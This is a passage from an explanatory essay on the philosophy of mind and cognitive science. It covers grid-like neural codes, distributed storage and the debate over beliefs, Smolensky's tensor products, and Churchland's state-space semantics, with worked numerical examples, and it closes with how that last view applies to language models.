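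Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, so they often use functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen to measure the combined activity of many thousands of cells. Kaya, Soltanipour and Treves (2020), in *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, explain how fMRI could reveal grid cells. Neighbouring grid cells share three axes, 60° apart. Their total activity should therefore depend on whether a person is moving along an axis or between two, and should rise and fall six times as the direction of movement goes round a full circle.

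Constantinescu's group used drawings of a bird whose neck and legs could change length. Each combination of lengths is a point in a two-dimensional space, and a steady change in both is a straight path through it. Participants first learned to associate certain bird shapes with Christmas symbols. In the scanner, they watched a bird change for one second, imagined it changing in the same way for four more seconds, and then chose the symbol for the shape it would have reached.

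The fMRI signal showed the sixfold pattern. If a participant's axes were at 15°, 75° and 135°, the signal would be strong when the legs grew almost four times as fast as the neck (a direction of 75°) and weak when both grew at the same rate (45°). The pattern appeared in much the same regions as in studies of spatial navigation, and it was consistent between sessions more than a week apart.

The researchers themselves urged caution in drawing conclusions about neurons from such a coarse signal. *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations* (2024) gives another reason for caution, which is that it is unclear how grid cells would produce a sixfold signal even during movement through real space. In its simulations, the best explanation was that cells also respond to head direction and favour directions along the grid's axes. People do not turn their heads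 when a bird's neck grows, so if that explanation is right, the brain would need some abstract counterpart of head direction.

The experimenters also built the flat space into the task by choosing two continuous features, training people on them and asking a question about direction. *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* (2022) points out that such tasks all involve very few features, so it is unknown whether the findings extend to less constrained thinking. Ordinary knowledge about birds, such as that they lay eggs, has no obvious place on a plane of neck and leg lengths.

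### Evidence since the bird experiment

*Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* (2024) reported similar signals for an abstract space of social characteristics, in both the entorhinal cortex and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain.

Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, arranged emotions by how pleasant and how intense they are. In a scanner, 18 people watched faces change expression and read pairs of phrases. In the prefrontal region, activity patterns for two paths along the estimated axes were slightly more alike (correlation 0.080) than patterns for one path along an axis and one between axes (0.073). Axes estimated from the phrases also worked for the faces, and vice versa, which suggests the effect doesn't depend only on what the stimuli look like. When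 they mapped the emotions by a different method, though, the axes carried over only from phrases to faces. They found no effect in the entorhinal cortex, where grid cells were first discovered, possibly because the scanner's signal was weaker there.

Rats may provide better evidence, because researchers can record from their neurons directly. Nautilus describes a 2017 study in which rats' place cells formed a map of sound frequencies, with different cells responding to different frequencies. The study shows that place cells can respond to more than places, although frequency has only one dimension.

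Other searches have found no sixfold pattern, including one by Kaya and colleagues that tested vowels. Vowels are a natural case because two resonant frequencies are usually enough to identify one. The researchers played Italian speakers glides through this two-dimensional space in 30 directions and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The responses seemed to follow phonetic features instead. The glides lasted only about a quarter of a second and the recording method was different, so this finding doesn't directly contradict the bird result.

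Kransberg, Sneve and colleagues (2025), in *Failure to replicate detection of grid‐cell like representations in human fMRI*, raise doubts about the measure itself. They scanned 64 adults moving through a virtual room, where the sixfold signal should be easiest to find, and the average effect was indistinguishable from zero. Their results are preliminary, and the participants moved passively, which could matter because the signal in the 2024 simulations depended considerably on how people move.

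Even if the sixfold signal is real, people might not rely on it. Ma and Kragel found no clear difference in its strength between trials where participants' judgements agreed with the consensus and trials where they didn't. They had expected this if the signal reflects an established map that doesn't depend on any particular decision. But it also means that the experiment doesn't link the signal to success, and exploitation requires that link. Distance-related activity in the same region did predict people's judgements, so they may have used the space in some other way. *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* (2025) reports that when the layout of a task rotated, people applied what they had learned to the new layout before the grid-like code had rotated to match, so presumably something else supported their early success.

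### What the map picture rules out

Even if people have inner maps, their beliefs may not be among them. *Mapping content* argues that the cognitive maps mammals use to navigate probably differ in structure from beliefs and desires. A brain could use maps to navigate and something more like sentences to reason about laws. Ordinary maps with words on them already mix the two formats.

Someone who accepts Ramsey's comparison denies that a belief is structured like a sentence, but not that it represents something. If Levin's learned space works as a map, it too represents something without being structured like a sentence. A harder problem for Levin's account is that maps have trouble expressing "or" and "every". Language models routinely use both words correctly, so they need more than concepts arranged by position, either a richer kind of space or knowledge in another format.

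## What happens to single beliefs when knowledge is spread over all the weights?

A list of sentences can have a separate sentence about Cedar, and a map can have a separate dot for it. Most trained neural networks have no such separate part for each fact. Each fact affects many weights, which also affect how the network handles many other facts. Since 1990, philosophers have debated an argument that if human memory works this way, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

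### Two towns in four weights

In the toy network of countries and capitals, each fact was stored in a single weight. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a scheme local if it uses one unit for each item. A distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units for each item, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items.

This definition combines spreading with sharing. A large drawing is spread over a page but doesn't share its part of the page with any other drawing. The philosopher Tim van Gelder thought sharing was what mattered, and his thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), defined distribution as superposition, the representation of several contents over the same space. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* explains that he applied the idea both to activity patterns over one set of units and to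 associations in one set of weights, which is called superposed storage.

Suppose a memory stores the map positions of two towns, Elm at (1, 2) and Oak at (3, 1). It has two input units, two output units and four weights. Each town has an input, called its key. Elm's key is (1, 1)/√2 and Oak's is (1, −1)/√2. Both keys have length 1, and they are at right angles. Storing a town means multiplying each coordinate of its position by each coordinate of its key, which gives one number for each weight. Each weight is the sum of its numbers for the two towns. Every entry in the table still has to be multiplied by 1/√2.

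| | Weights into first output unit | Weights into second output unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elm's contribution | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Oak's contribution | (3, −3) | (1, −1) |
| Stored weights | (4, −2) | (3, 1) |

Each output unit takes the dot product of its weights with the key. Elm's key gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is Elm's position. Oak's key gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is Oak's position. Yet all four weights depend on both towns. The weight 4, for example, is 1 from Elm plus 3 from Oak.

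We can still remove one town from the memory and keep the other. Subtracting Elm's contribution changes all four weights, after which Elm's key returns (0, 0) and Oak's key still returns (3, 1). So we can add or remove a stored item independently even though it has no weights of its own.

Whether these weights count as superposed also depends on which keys the network uses. The same four weights turn the key (1, 0) into (4, 3)/√2 and the key (0, 1) into (−2, 1)/√2. If the network only ever received those two keys, it would be storing each item locally, in its own two weights. Van Gelder likewise noted that superposition comes in degrees and depends on how one defines and measures the resources the items share.

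The recall is exact only because the keys are at right angles. Hinton and colleagues point out that such keys prevent both interference between memories and generalisation, which they consider one of the most interesting properties of distributed representations. In their example, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. If the keys for the two animals have a cosine of 0.8, anything stored under "chimpanzee" comes back at 80% strength under "gorilla". Learning that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions would then weaken the link between onions and what the codes for all apes share, but keep the link between onions and what is specific to chimpanzees.

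Overlap also means that new learning can damage what is already stored. If the town memory learns a third town with the key (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.71 with both existing keys, the correction for the new town will move the answers for Elm and Oak by 71% as much. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, argued that this kind of overlap is why new information destroys old information in networks that don't keep practising the old. In *Superpositional connectionism*, the philosopher Andy Clark observes that differences between storage schemes show up mostly during learning and later retraining. Two networks that give the same answers could therefore forget very different things when they are retrained.

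### Sixteen facts about dogs, cats and fish

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon, 1990) begins with what common sense assumes about beliefs. People can lose beliefs one at a time, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. People can also reason from one belief without using another. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough to conclude that the butler is lying, and common sense assumes that there is normally a fact about which one Clouseau used.

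Ramsey and colleagues use the term propositional modularity for the assumptions that beliefs are separate states, have meanings, and cause other beliefs and behaviour. Older models of memory fit these assumptions well. In a semantic network, for example, labelled links connect labelled points, so a researcher can delete "cats have paws" without changing anything else.

They then trained a small neural network, Network A, to judge 16 sentences such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", two sentences it had not been trained on.

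No part of Network A corresponds to "Dogs have fur". Every answer depends on many weights and hidden units, each of which contributes to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one sentence helped produce its answer to another. They also trained Network B on the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra sentence. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even after identical training.

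The choice of sentences may also have affected the result. Each input has eight digits for the animal and eight for the property. For dogs and cats, every true sentence has at least four 1s in its property code, and every false one has two. For fish it is the other way round. A network that learned only this rule would classify all 16 sentences and the two new ones correctly. It would have no part for "Dogs have fur" because it would not have stored that as a separate fact. Network A may not have learned the rule, but 16 unrelated facts would have been a better test.

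Ramsey and colleagues concluded that beliefs do not exist if two conditions hold. The first is that the best account of human memory turns out to be a network with widely distributed storage, whose hidden units don't stand for anything recognisable. The second is that this account is a theory of psychology and not just of the hardware on which psychology runs. Beliefs would then be no more real than phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. They took no position on whether human memory is like this, and acknowledged that a critic could instead argue that, since people obviously have beliefs, such networks must be the wrong account of human memory.

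Even if common sense is wrong about beliefs, beliefs may still exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but the planets exist. Ramsey and colleagues treated the step to "there are no beliefs" as a judgement about how much the new theory's states differ from the old theory's.

Stich later stopped defending this step. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, he concluded that no theory of reference settles such cases, and that "there are no beliefs" is probably neither true nor false.

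Even if the argument succeeds, it is an argument against belief, not representation. Ramsey and colleagues themselves write that both networks store or represent the information that dogs have fur. Similarly, in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, Churchland and Sejnowski (1990) reject the idea that the brain applies rules of logic to sentences, but still ask how networks of neurons represent the world.

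### Where separate beliefs might be

Several critics looked for beliefs in Network A's activations. When the input is "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 (as percentages of full activity), a single point in a four-dimensional state space. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs outlast activations. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it, but a network has only one overall activation pattern at a time.

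A lasting disposition to produce the pattern seems a better candidate for a belief than the pattern itself. A sugar lump is soluble even when it is dry, and Network A is disposed to produce the pattern even while it is processing something else. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that such dispositions last, but objected that the same weights underlie all of them, so one can't be active while another is idle. If so, Clouseau's belief about the train could never act without his belief about the hotel.

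Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. This test doesn't require each belief to have its own part of the network. Someone who sees a car crash and calls an ambulance wouldn't have called without believing there had been a crash, but would have called without believing that cats have fur. Stich answered that the test fails for Clouseau. Even if the train belief alone led him to his conclusion, without it he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and concluded the same thing.

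Stich's objection is a good one, but it applies to any case with a backup cause, whether memory consists of weights or of sentences. With sentences, a researcher could settle the matter by checking which ones the system had used. The town memory allows a similar check. For any input x, its output is:

(Elm's key · x) × Elm's position + (Oak's key · x) × Oak's position

When x is Elm's key, the second dot product is 0, so Oak's stored position contributes nothing. When x is (1, 0), both dot products are 0.71, so both positions contribute. There is therefore a definite answer to whether a particular memory was active, even though every weight serves both memories. Haybron (2000) argued in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks* that any problem with explaining a network's behaviour by selected stored items comes from superposition, not from distribution.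 The town memory shows that even superposition doesn't always create the problem. However, checking whether a memory was active requires knowing which keys the town memory uses, and the same check won't transfer directly to Network A, because its hidden units are nonlinear and contributions no longer simply add up.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, questioned why separate beliefs should need separate parts. Geneticists can say that a gene causes sickle cell anaemia even if the complicated chemical structure that makes up the gene has no distinct role in biochemistry. Beliefs could likewise be separate in psychology without being separate in a theory of weights and units. She also cites a simple distributed network, built by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single representation. She points out that older models have a similar difficulty,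 since nobody could store a separate sentence for every belief they have.

Egan's reply works well for Henry, because a change to many weights can remove one memory, as it did with Elm. Clouseau's case is harder to answer. If he used the train belief and not the hotel belief, his brain must have worked differently than if he had used only the hotel belief, even if the difference is scattered and hard to describe.

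Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, went further and treated talk of beliefs as describing what a whole person can do, not any part inside them. On this view, failing to find a separate part for each belief would not show that people lack beliefs. But it also means we can't use the inner workings to decide which belief Clouseau used, the question that made separate beliefs seem necessary.

How far a given network spreads its knowledge is an empirical question. LibreTexts describes a study in which Medler, Dawson and Kingstone trained a network on a logic problem, then disabled its 16 hidden units one at a time. Some units had much more specific roles than others, and losing those caused more severe and more specific errors. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone found hidden but separate encodings in networks like theirs. Some findings suggest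 that language models have such encodings. For example, *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes edits after which a model answered as if the Eiffel Tower were in Berlin.

### John loves Mary, and Mary loves John

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used systematicity to argue against neural networks. Systematicity is the link between thoughts like "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John," which Fodor took as evidence for a language of thought. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* describes them as arguing that networks can't account for such links unless they implement a language of thought. This is a problem for defenders of networks because, as Green explains it, networks then model thought only to the extent that they implement a symbol system, and to that extent the symbol system is the interesting part.

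It is easy to see why combining vectors might be a problem. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary be (3, 1). Adding the two vectors gives (4, 3) whoever loves whom. Paul Smolensky's solution, the tensor product, gives each role its own vector as well. The network multiplies each coordinate of a person's vector by each coordinate of the role's vector, then adds the results for both people. If the lover's role is (1, 1)/√2 and the loved one's is (1, −1)/√2, the two sentences become four activations each, again multiplied by 1/√2:

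| Sentence | First two activations | Last two activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| John loves Mary | (4, −2) | (3, 1) |
| Mary loves John | (4, 2) | (3, −1) |

Taking the dot product of each pair of activations with the lover's role identifies who does the loving. The upper row gives (1, 2), which is John, and the lower row gives (3, 1), which is Mary. No single unit represents John in either sentence. The method works for any person in any role, so a network that can encode one sentence can encode the other. But it needs many units. With 1,000 numbers for each person and 10 for each role, a sentence takes 10,000 activations, and putting one sentence inside another multiplies that number again.

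The weights that stored the map positions of Elm and Oak in the town memory are the same numbers that store "John loves Mary", a sentence with parts and roles. So we can't tell whether a network's contents are map-like or sentence-like just from knowing that it superposes them. Hinton and colleagues had already suggested that distributed representations are best seen as one way of implementing schemes such as semantic networks. Van Gelder held instead that distribution is incompatible with symbols as cognitive science usually defines them. He is right if a symbol must be a separate physical item, like a word on a page. But the tensor product has discrete parts and a rule for combining them, and the network can recover and use each part, which is most of what people want from symbols.

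This also makes the rejoinder to Smolensky hard to dismiss. If the tensor product works by having parts and roles, it arguably succeeds because it implements symbols, as Fodor and Pylyshyn said a successful network would have to. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) counts Smolensky's proposal among several attempts to meet their challenge, and finds it generally unclear whether any of them did. Chater and Oaksford had argued in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990) that many researchers had already built structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

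"Only an implementation" would be a fair description if the symbols accounted for everything the network does, as they do when the roles are exactly at right angles. If the roles' cosine is 0.1, asking for the lover in "John loves Mary" returns John plus a tenth of Mary, or (1.3, 2.1). With enough overlap, the network would start to confuse who loves whom, and a theory that mentioned only symbols would not predict when. Smolensky compared symbolic models to classical mechanics and networks to quantum mechanics, which classical mechanics approximates well within limits. Whether the comparison fits human thought depends on whether people make the errors that overlapping vectors would produce.

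In the 1990s, networks often failed at systematicity. Phillips (1994) argued in *Connectionism and Systematicity* that the standard designs of the time could not show a strong form of it. Current language models are far more capable, and they learned to handle sentences like these without anyone building in a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticised connectionism for treating learning as "basically a sort of statistical modeling". Rothschild (2026) counters in *The New Associationism* that the success of language models shows how powerful such modelling can be, but grants that there is still room for debate about how well they capture the systematic side of human thought.

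Good performance counts against the idea that statistical learning could never produce systematic behaviour. It doesn't refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, because they always allowed that a network could be systematic by implementing symbols. Researchers have to examine a language model's activations while it processes both sentences to find out whether it behaves systematically by binding people to roles.

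## Can a concept be a position in a state space?

Jerry Fodor thought that having a concept of dogs means having something like a word for dogs in an inner language. For decades, the philosopher Paul Churchland defended a different view, which he called state-space semantics. *Neurosemantics* (Churchland, 2007) treats concepts as points, regions or trajectories in the space of possible activation patterns. A region might stand for dogs in general, and a trajectory for something that unfolds over time, such as a dog's run.

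Isaac (2014), in *Review of Paul M. Churchland, Plato's Camera*, describes one of Churchland's favourite examples, a network trained to reproduce pictures of faces after compressing them through a small layer of hidden units. The network received no labels for male or female, but after training the two groups lay in separate regions of the hidden layer's state space, and pictures of the same person lay close together.

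On Churchland's view, a region is the one for female faces because of where it lies relative to the other regions. Rotating the whole space would change the coordinates but not the concepts, because each face would keep the same neighbours at the same distances.

### A landscape and a location on it

Imagine a tiny network that learns to tell fruits apart by colour. It receives two numbers for each fruit, its redness and how brightly it is lit, and multiplies each by a weight. Both weights start at 1. Training raises the redness weight to 2 and lowers the lighting weight to 0.5, because redness helps with the task and lighting doesn't.

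| Fruit | Activation before training | Activation after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tomato in sunlight | (0.9, 0.9) | (1.8, 0.45) |
| Tomato in shade | (0.9, 0.3) | (1.8, 0.15) |
| Lime in sunlight | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.45) |

Before training, the sunlit tomato is 0.6 from the shaded one and 0.8 from the lime. Training halves the first distance to 0.3 and doubles the second to 1.6. The same two weights also determine where the network will put fruits it has never processed.

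The arrangement lasts as long as the weights do, whereas an activation such as (1.8, 0.45) lasts only while the network processes that tomato. Churchland (2012), in *Plato's camera*, calls these enduring and ephemeral representations. The enduring one is a landscape that the brain learns slowly and that reflects what is generally true of faces, colours or fruits. The ephemeral one is a location on that landscape, which represents the thing in front of the thinker now. Isaac calls picking out a location in this way "indexing", like putting a finger on a map to show where you are.

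So Churchland can accept both stored structure and position. The weights store the landscape, and recognising a tomato means reaching a position on it. He also regards the landscape as a map of its subject, which makes it a representation.

The landscape consists of all the patterns that the weights would produce for different inputs, so no single activation contains the whole of it. *The View from Vector Space* (Stein, 2014) describes it as a standing possibility of representing things. Churchland can use this to answer the objection that beliefs outlast activations, at least for general knowledge such as what tomatoes look like.

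It is less clear whether Churchland identifies knowledge with the weights or with the landscape they produce. McCauley (1993), in *Brainwork*, finds both ideas in his earlier work. Churchland argued that we can predict how experience will change the way a network divides up its space if we know its weights, but not if we know only the current divisions. But he also wrote that people react to the world in similar ways because their spaces have similar divisions, although their connections differ in detail. Similarly, changing the fruit network's weights to −2 and 0.5 would produce a mirror image of its landscape with exactly the same distances. The landscape is therefore better for explaining why two people agree, while the weights are better for explaining what each will learn next.

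### Colours and convex regions

The Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed a related theory of conceptual spaces. Their dimensions are qualities such as size or hue, whereas the dimensions of Churchland's spaces are the activity levels of neurons. Gärdenfors thinks this level of description explains more about how people form concepts than symbolic or connectionist theories do.

Colour is his standard example, with dimensions of hue, saturation and brightness. At a fixed brightness, the colours form a disc. Hue is the angle around the disc, and saturation is the distance from the grey centre. The property of being green is a region of this space.

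Gärdenfors proposed that a property is natural only if its region is convex. *Criteria of naturalness in conceptual spaces* explains that a convex region contains every point between any two of its points. Take a yellowish green with a hue of 90° and a bluish green with a hue of 150°, both with a saturation of 10. The point halfway between them has a hue of 120° and a saturation of about 8.7, so it is a slightly greyer green. Anyone who calls the first two colours green should call this one green too. "Red or blue-green" is not convex, because the straight line from red to blue-green passes through grey. If people's categories are convex, a child can learn a colour word from a few examples and apply it to the colours in between.

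If people sort things by the nearest prototype, or most typical example, and measure nearness by straight-line distance, their categories are convex regions. Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, objects that other distance rules, such as one that also considers how many examples a category rests on, produce other shapes. Suppose two prototypes are at 0 and 6 on a line, and distances from the second are halved because it rests on more examples. The second category then covers everything above 2 and everything below −6, with the first category in between, so it is not convex. Only experiments can show whether people follow such a rule.

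Most of the support for convexity comes from simple domains like colour, and nouns are harder to account for. On Hernández-Conde's account of the theory, the concept of an apple would combine regions from several domains, such as colour, shape and taste, with information about how important each domain is and how the regions go together, so it would not be a position in any one of those spaces. Douven and Gärdenfors (2019), in *What are natural concepts?*, later suggested that natural concepts are the cells of an optimally designed similarity space, which makes good design the test of naturalness.

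### Fodor and Lepore's challenge

If a concept is a position in a state space, we need some way to tell when two people have the same concept. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argued in 1992 that Churchland couldn't provide one. They set out the problem at greater length in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999).

They first argue that the distance between two points in a state space depends on the space's dimensions. Suppose a space of faces has nose width as one of its dimensions, and faces close together in it look alike. If we replace nose width with the weight of the face's owner, closeness no longer predicts whether faces look alike. So we can compare where two people place a face only if their spaces have the same dimensions. We also have to choose the dimensions. We could place apples in a space of colours, since typical apples are red, but we could equally place red in a space of fruits.

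To establish that two people share a dimension, we have to say what it represents, such as redness. Its position in a further space can't settle this, because the same question would arise about that space's dimensions, and so on without end. Churchland could say instead that the dimension represents redness because red things cause activity along it. But Fodor and Lepore ask why, if a causal link is enough for redness, a causal link to dogs isn't enough for the concept of a dog. If it were, the concept's position would play no part in fixing what it means.

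Finally, two people never share a whole space. For example, one person may think that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's concept of Nebraska has a place on a dimension that the second person's space lacks. We can't tell from the geometry how much two people's spaces can differ in this way before their concepts of Nebraska stop being similar.

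Fodor and Lepore think that choosing the dimensions of a concept raises an old problem. Anyone who ties the meaning of a word to people's beliefs has to say which beliefs belong to the meaning and which are just opinions about the thing the word refers to. Choosing dimensions requires the same decision, and Fodor and Lepore doubt that there is a principled way to make it.

They also doubt that similar concepts would be good enough. Being in a deathbed coma is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Someone who wants a diamond may have no interest in a stone that merely resembles one. This argument is weaker than it looks, since a concept that occupies a region can still have a sharp boundary. The region for being dead could border the region for being in a coma without overlapping it. If two people draw the boundary slightly differently, they will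 disagree about a few cases, as people often do.

### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) accepted that a state's meaning depends on its relations to other states, but denied that comparing two spaces requires matching their dimensions. They proposed measuring the distances between activation patterns within each network and then comparing the two lists of distances.

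Suppose one network has two hidden units and represents red as (0.1, 0.1), orange as (0.4, 0.1) and blue as (0.1, 0.5). Another has three hidden units and represents them as (0.1, 0.1, 0.5), (0.1, 0.7, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1, 0.5).

| Pair | Distance with two hidden units | Distance with three hidden units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red and orange | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Red and blue | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Orange and blue | 0.5 | 1.0 |

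Each distance in the second network is twice the matching distance in the first, so the correlation between the two lists is 1, the highest possible. Calculating it doesn't require knowing what any unit stands for. The correlation also stays the same if either space as a whole is uniformly scaled, rotated, reflected or shifted.

Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave the samples to the networks in four codes, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species. Three of the codes used readings of the light at 12 wavelengths. One gave each reading as a number between 0 and 1, another wrote it in binary, and a third spread it over five units. The remaining code, which they called sequential, gave only a sample's place in a list, so sample 345 became (0.3, 0.4, 0.5). The list was sorted by colour,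 so this code carried some colour information, but in an awkward form. In this code, sample 345 is as far from sample 245 as sample 245 is from sample 244.

In the first experiment every network had three hidden units, and five networks learned each code from different random starting weights. For each network, the researchers calculated the distance between every two samples, which makes 196,251 distances. In the second experiment they varied the number of hidden units from one to ten and used only two codes, the sequential one and the full set of 61 light readings. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The correlations for the others were:

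| Networks compared | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same code | above 0.87 | about 0.93 on average |
| Different codes for the light readings | above 0.8 | not tested |
| Light readings and sequential code | somewhat lower | about 0.3 |

This is good evidence that networks of different sizes can arrive at much the same arrangement. The 0.93 in the second experiment comes from networks with three to ten hidden units, so arrangements can be compared even when they differ in their number of dimensions.

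The evidence about different senses is weaker. To the researchers' surprise, the three codes for light were already similar before any learning. Distances between samples in two of them had a correlation of nearly 1, and those in the binary code correlated at about 0.6 with both. The 0.3 came from the sequential code, the only one that differed much. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was probably because they had trained the networks for less time in the second experiment. In a longer paper in 2000, they compared the rank order of the distances instead and found close agreement across codes as well.

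The shared task probably explains some of the agreement. A network that sorts samples into five tight clusters will place samples of the same colour closer together than samples of different colours, however they are arranged in finer detail, and this alone raises the correlation. But the task doesn't guarantee a high correlation, since the networks with different codes scored no better than 0.3.

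### Neural similarity and similarity of meaning

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. They replied that he had confused two kinds of space. The axes of a neural space are neurons, but the dimensions they had asked about were properties such as redness or closeness to Guadalajara. In their view, Laakso and Cottrell had shown at most that two networks can be in similar states despite having different numbers of units. The original question was how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts, and Fodor and Lepore saw no reason to assume that similar brain states have similar meanings.

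The design of the experiments supports them on this. Every network learned the same five labels for the same samples, so in effect they all classified colours the same way. A better test of the challenge would compare networks that had learned to classify colours differently, for instance one that classed turquoise as green and another that classed it as blue.

Part of Fodor and Lepore's rejoinder doesn't apply to Laakso and Cottrell's measure, though, because the measure uses all the distances in both spaces. Fodor and Lepore treat the proposal as fitting a smaller space inside a larger one, and object that this doesn't preserve concepts. Two people might agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, while one of them also thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. Placing the simpler space inside the richer one would hide this disagreement. With Laakso and Cottrell's measure, if that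 belief places rocks closer to animals, the distances will differ and the correlation will fall, as it should.

The measure can't provide a cut-off correlation below which two people no longer have the same concept. It also gives only one number for a whole space. Two people who agree about everything except rocks could score very high, and the score wouldn't show that they disagree about rocks. Someone who thinks that concepts are shared only to a degree doesn't need a cut-off, but would still want to know which concepts are shared.

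Laakso and Cottrell reasoned that if distances capture meaning, then comparing distances compares meanings. Their results therefore support the claim that Churchland's state-space semantics provides a way to compare meanings across different thinkers. The results don't show that the theory is true, because they leave open whether distances capture meaning.

To compare the networks, the researchers had to match each point in one with a point in the other, and they paired points that the same colour sample had produced. The philosopher Evan Tiffany complained that this was cheating, because Churchland wanted meaning to depend only on relations inside the network. In *Neurophilosophy at Work*, Churchland concedes that Laakso and Cottrell paired the points this way but argues that they didn't need to, because the shapes alone can determine the pairing. With three colours there are six possible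 pairings, and in the example above only one makes the distances match.

This works as long as the shape isn't symmetrical, but unrelated things can have the same shape. The distances among red, orange and blue in the smaller network are in the ratio 3 to 4 to 5, as were the distances among Birch, Cedar and Alder on the traveller's old map. If shape alone determined meaning, the network's concept of red would mean the same as the traveller's dot for Birch. Isaac makes a similar point when he notes that France is roughly a hexagon, but not every hexagon represents France. A larger set of concepts would have fewer accidental matches, but a matching shape would still not connect the concepts to colours or the dots to towns.

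The arrangement of points also doesn't show what a system does with them. Fodor and Lepore imagine a pattern of activity that makes an animal flee. If the same neurons were part of a larger brain, with the connections among them unchanged, the same pattern might not make the animal flee. Neuroscientists now often compare brains with artificial networks by comparing distances, much as Laakso and Cottrell did. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that this can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanisms. Townsend (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to test Churchland's account against other theories of what networks represent. There are now many competing measures of similarity, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* reports that researchers still haven't settled what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

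### Innate faces and smashed tomatoes

Churchland presented his account as an alternative to innate concepts and the language of thought. According to a critical review of *Plato's Camera* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he never shows that the account is incompatible with either.

Churchland argued against innate concepts on the grounds that humans have far too few genes to specify all the connections in a brain. The reviewers answer that nobody believes genes do this. Defenders of innateness claim only that some features of the mind develop without learning, through an interaction of genes, growth and environment. Monkeys that had never seen a face, because the people who raised them wore masks, could still tell faces apart almost as well as other monkeys. A landscape for faces could therefore have some of its shape before experience begins. State-space semantics describes the landscape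 but leaves open how much of it is learned.

The objection about the language of thought is more fundamental. The enduring landscape covers what things of some kind are generally like, and the ephemeral activation covers what is happening now. Memories of particular events don't fit into either. In the reviewers' example, someone remembers three red tomatoes falling on the kitchen floor and smashing. The memory lasts, so it isn't a passing activation, but it also isn't a region in a space of colours or vegetables. It seems to need lasting links between the regions for red, tomatoes, three and the kitchen. Ordinary facts raise the same problem, because someone who learns where a colleague lives must link that colleague's face to a place.

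The reviewers conclude that such a memory has separate, reusable parts and is therefore a sentence in the language of thought. This conclusion is a little hasty, because a sentence also needs a way to mark roles, such as Smolensky's tensor product. But they are right that Churchland's two levels leave something out. "Paris is the capital of France" connects two particular things, so a landscape could include it only if the offset from countries to capitals were regular enough.

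A theorist could accept everything Churchland says about concepts as regions and still hold that thinkers combine those concepts into sentences in a language of thought. Churchland's account would then describe the vocabulary of that language but not its grammar.

### Churchland and language models

Churchland developed his view with small networks that recognised faces, colours or sounds. In *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Matthew Brown argues that this view is also the place to start for anyone who wants to understand language models. Brown discloses that Churchland chaired his dissertation committee.

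Brown argues that Churchland's account was always about artificial networks. Churchland hoped that such networks were good models of the brain, but even if they aren't, his description of concepts as regions in a learned space still applies to the networks themselves. Brown uses the account to answer the common claim that language models can't reason or know anything because reasoning follows logical steps and knowledge requires a model of the world. If Churchland is right, Brown replies, reasoning is the transformation of vectors in a space that maps the subject, and that space is the model of the world.

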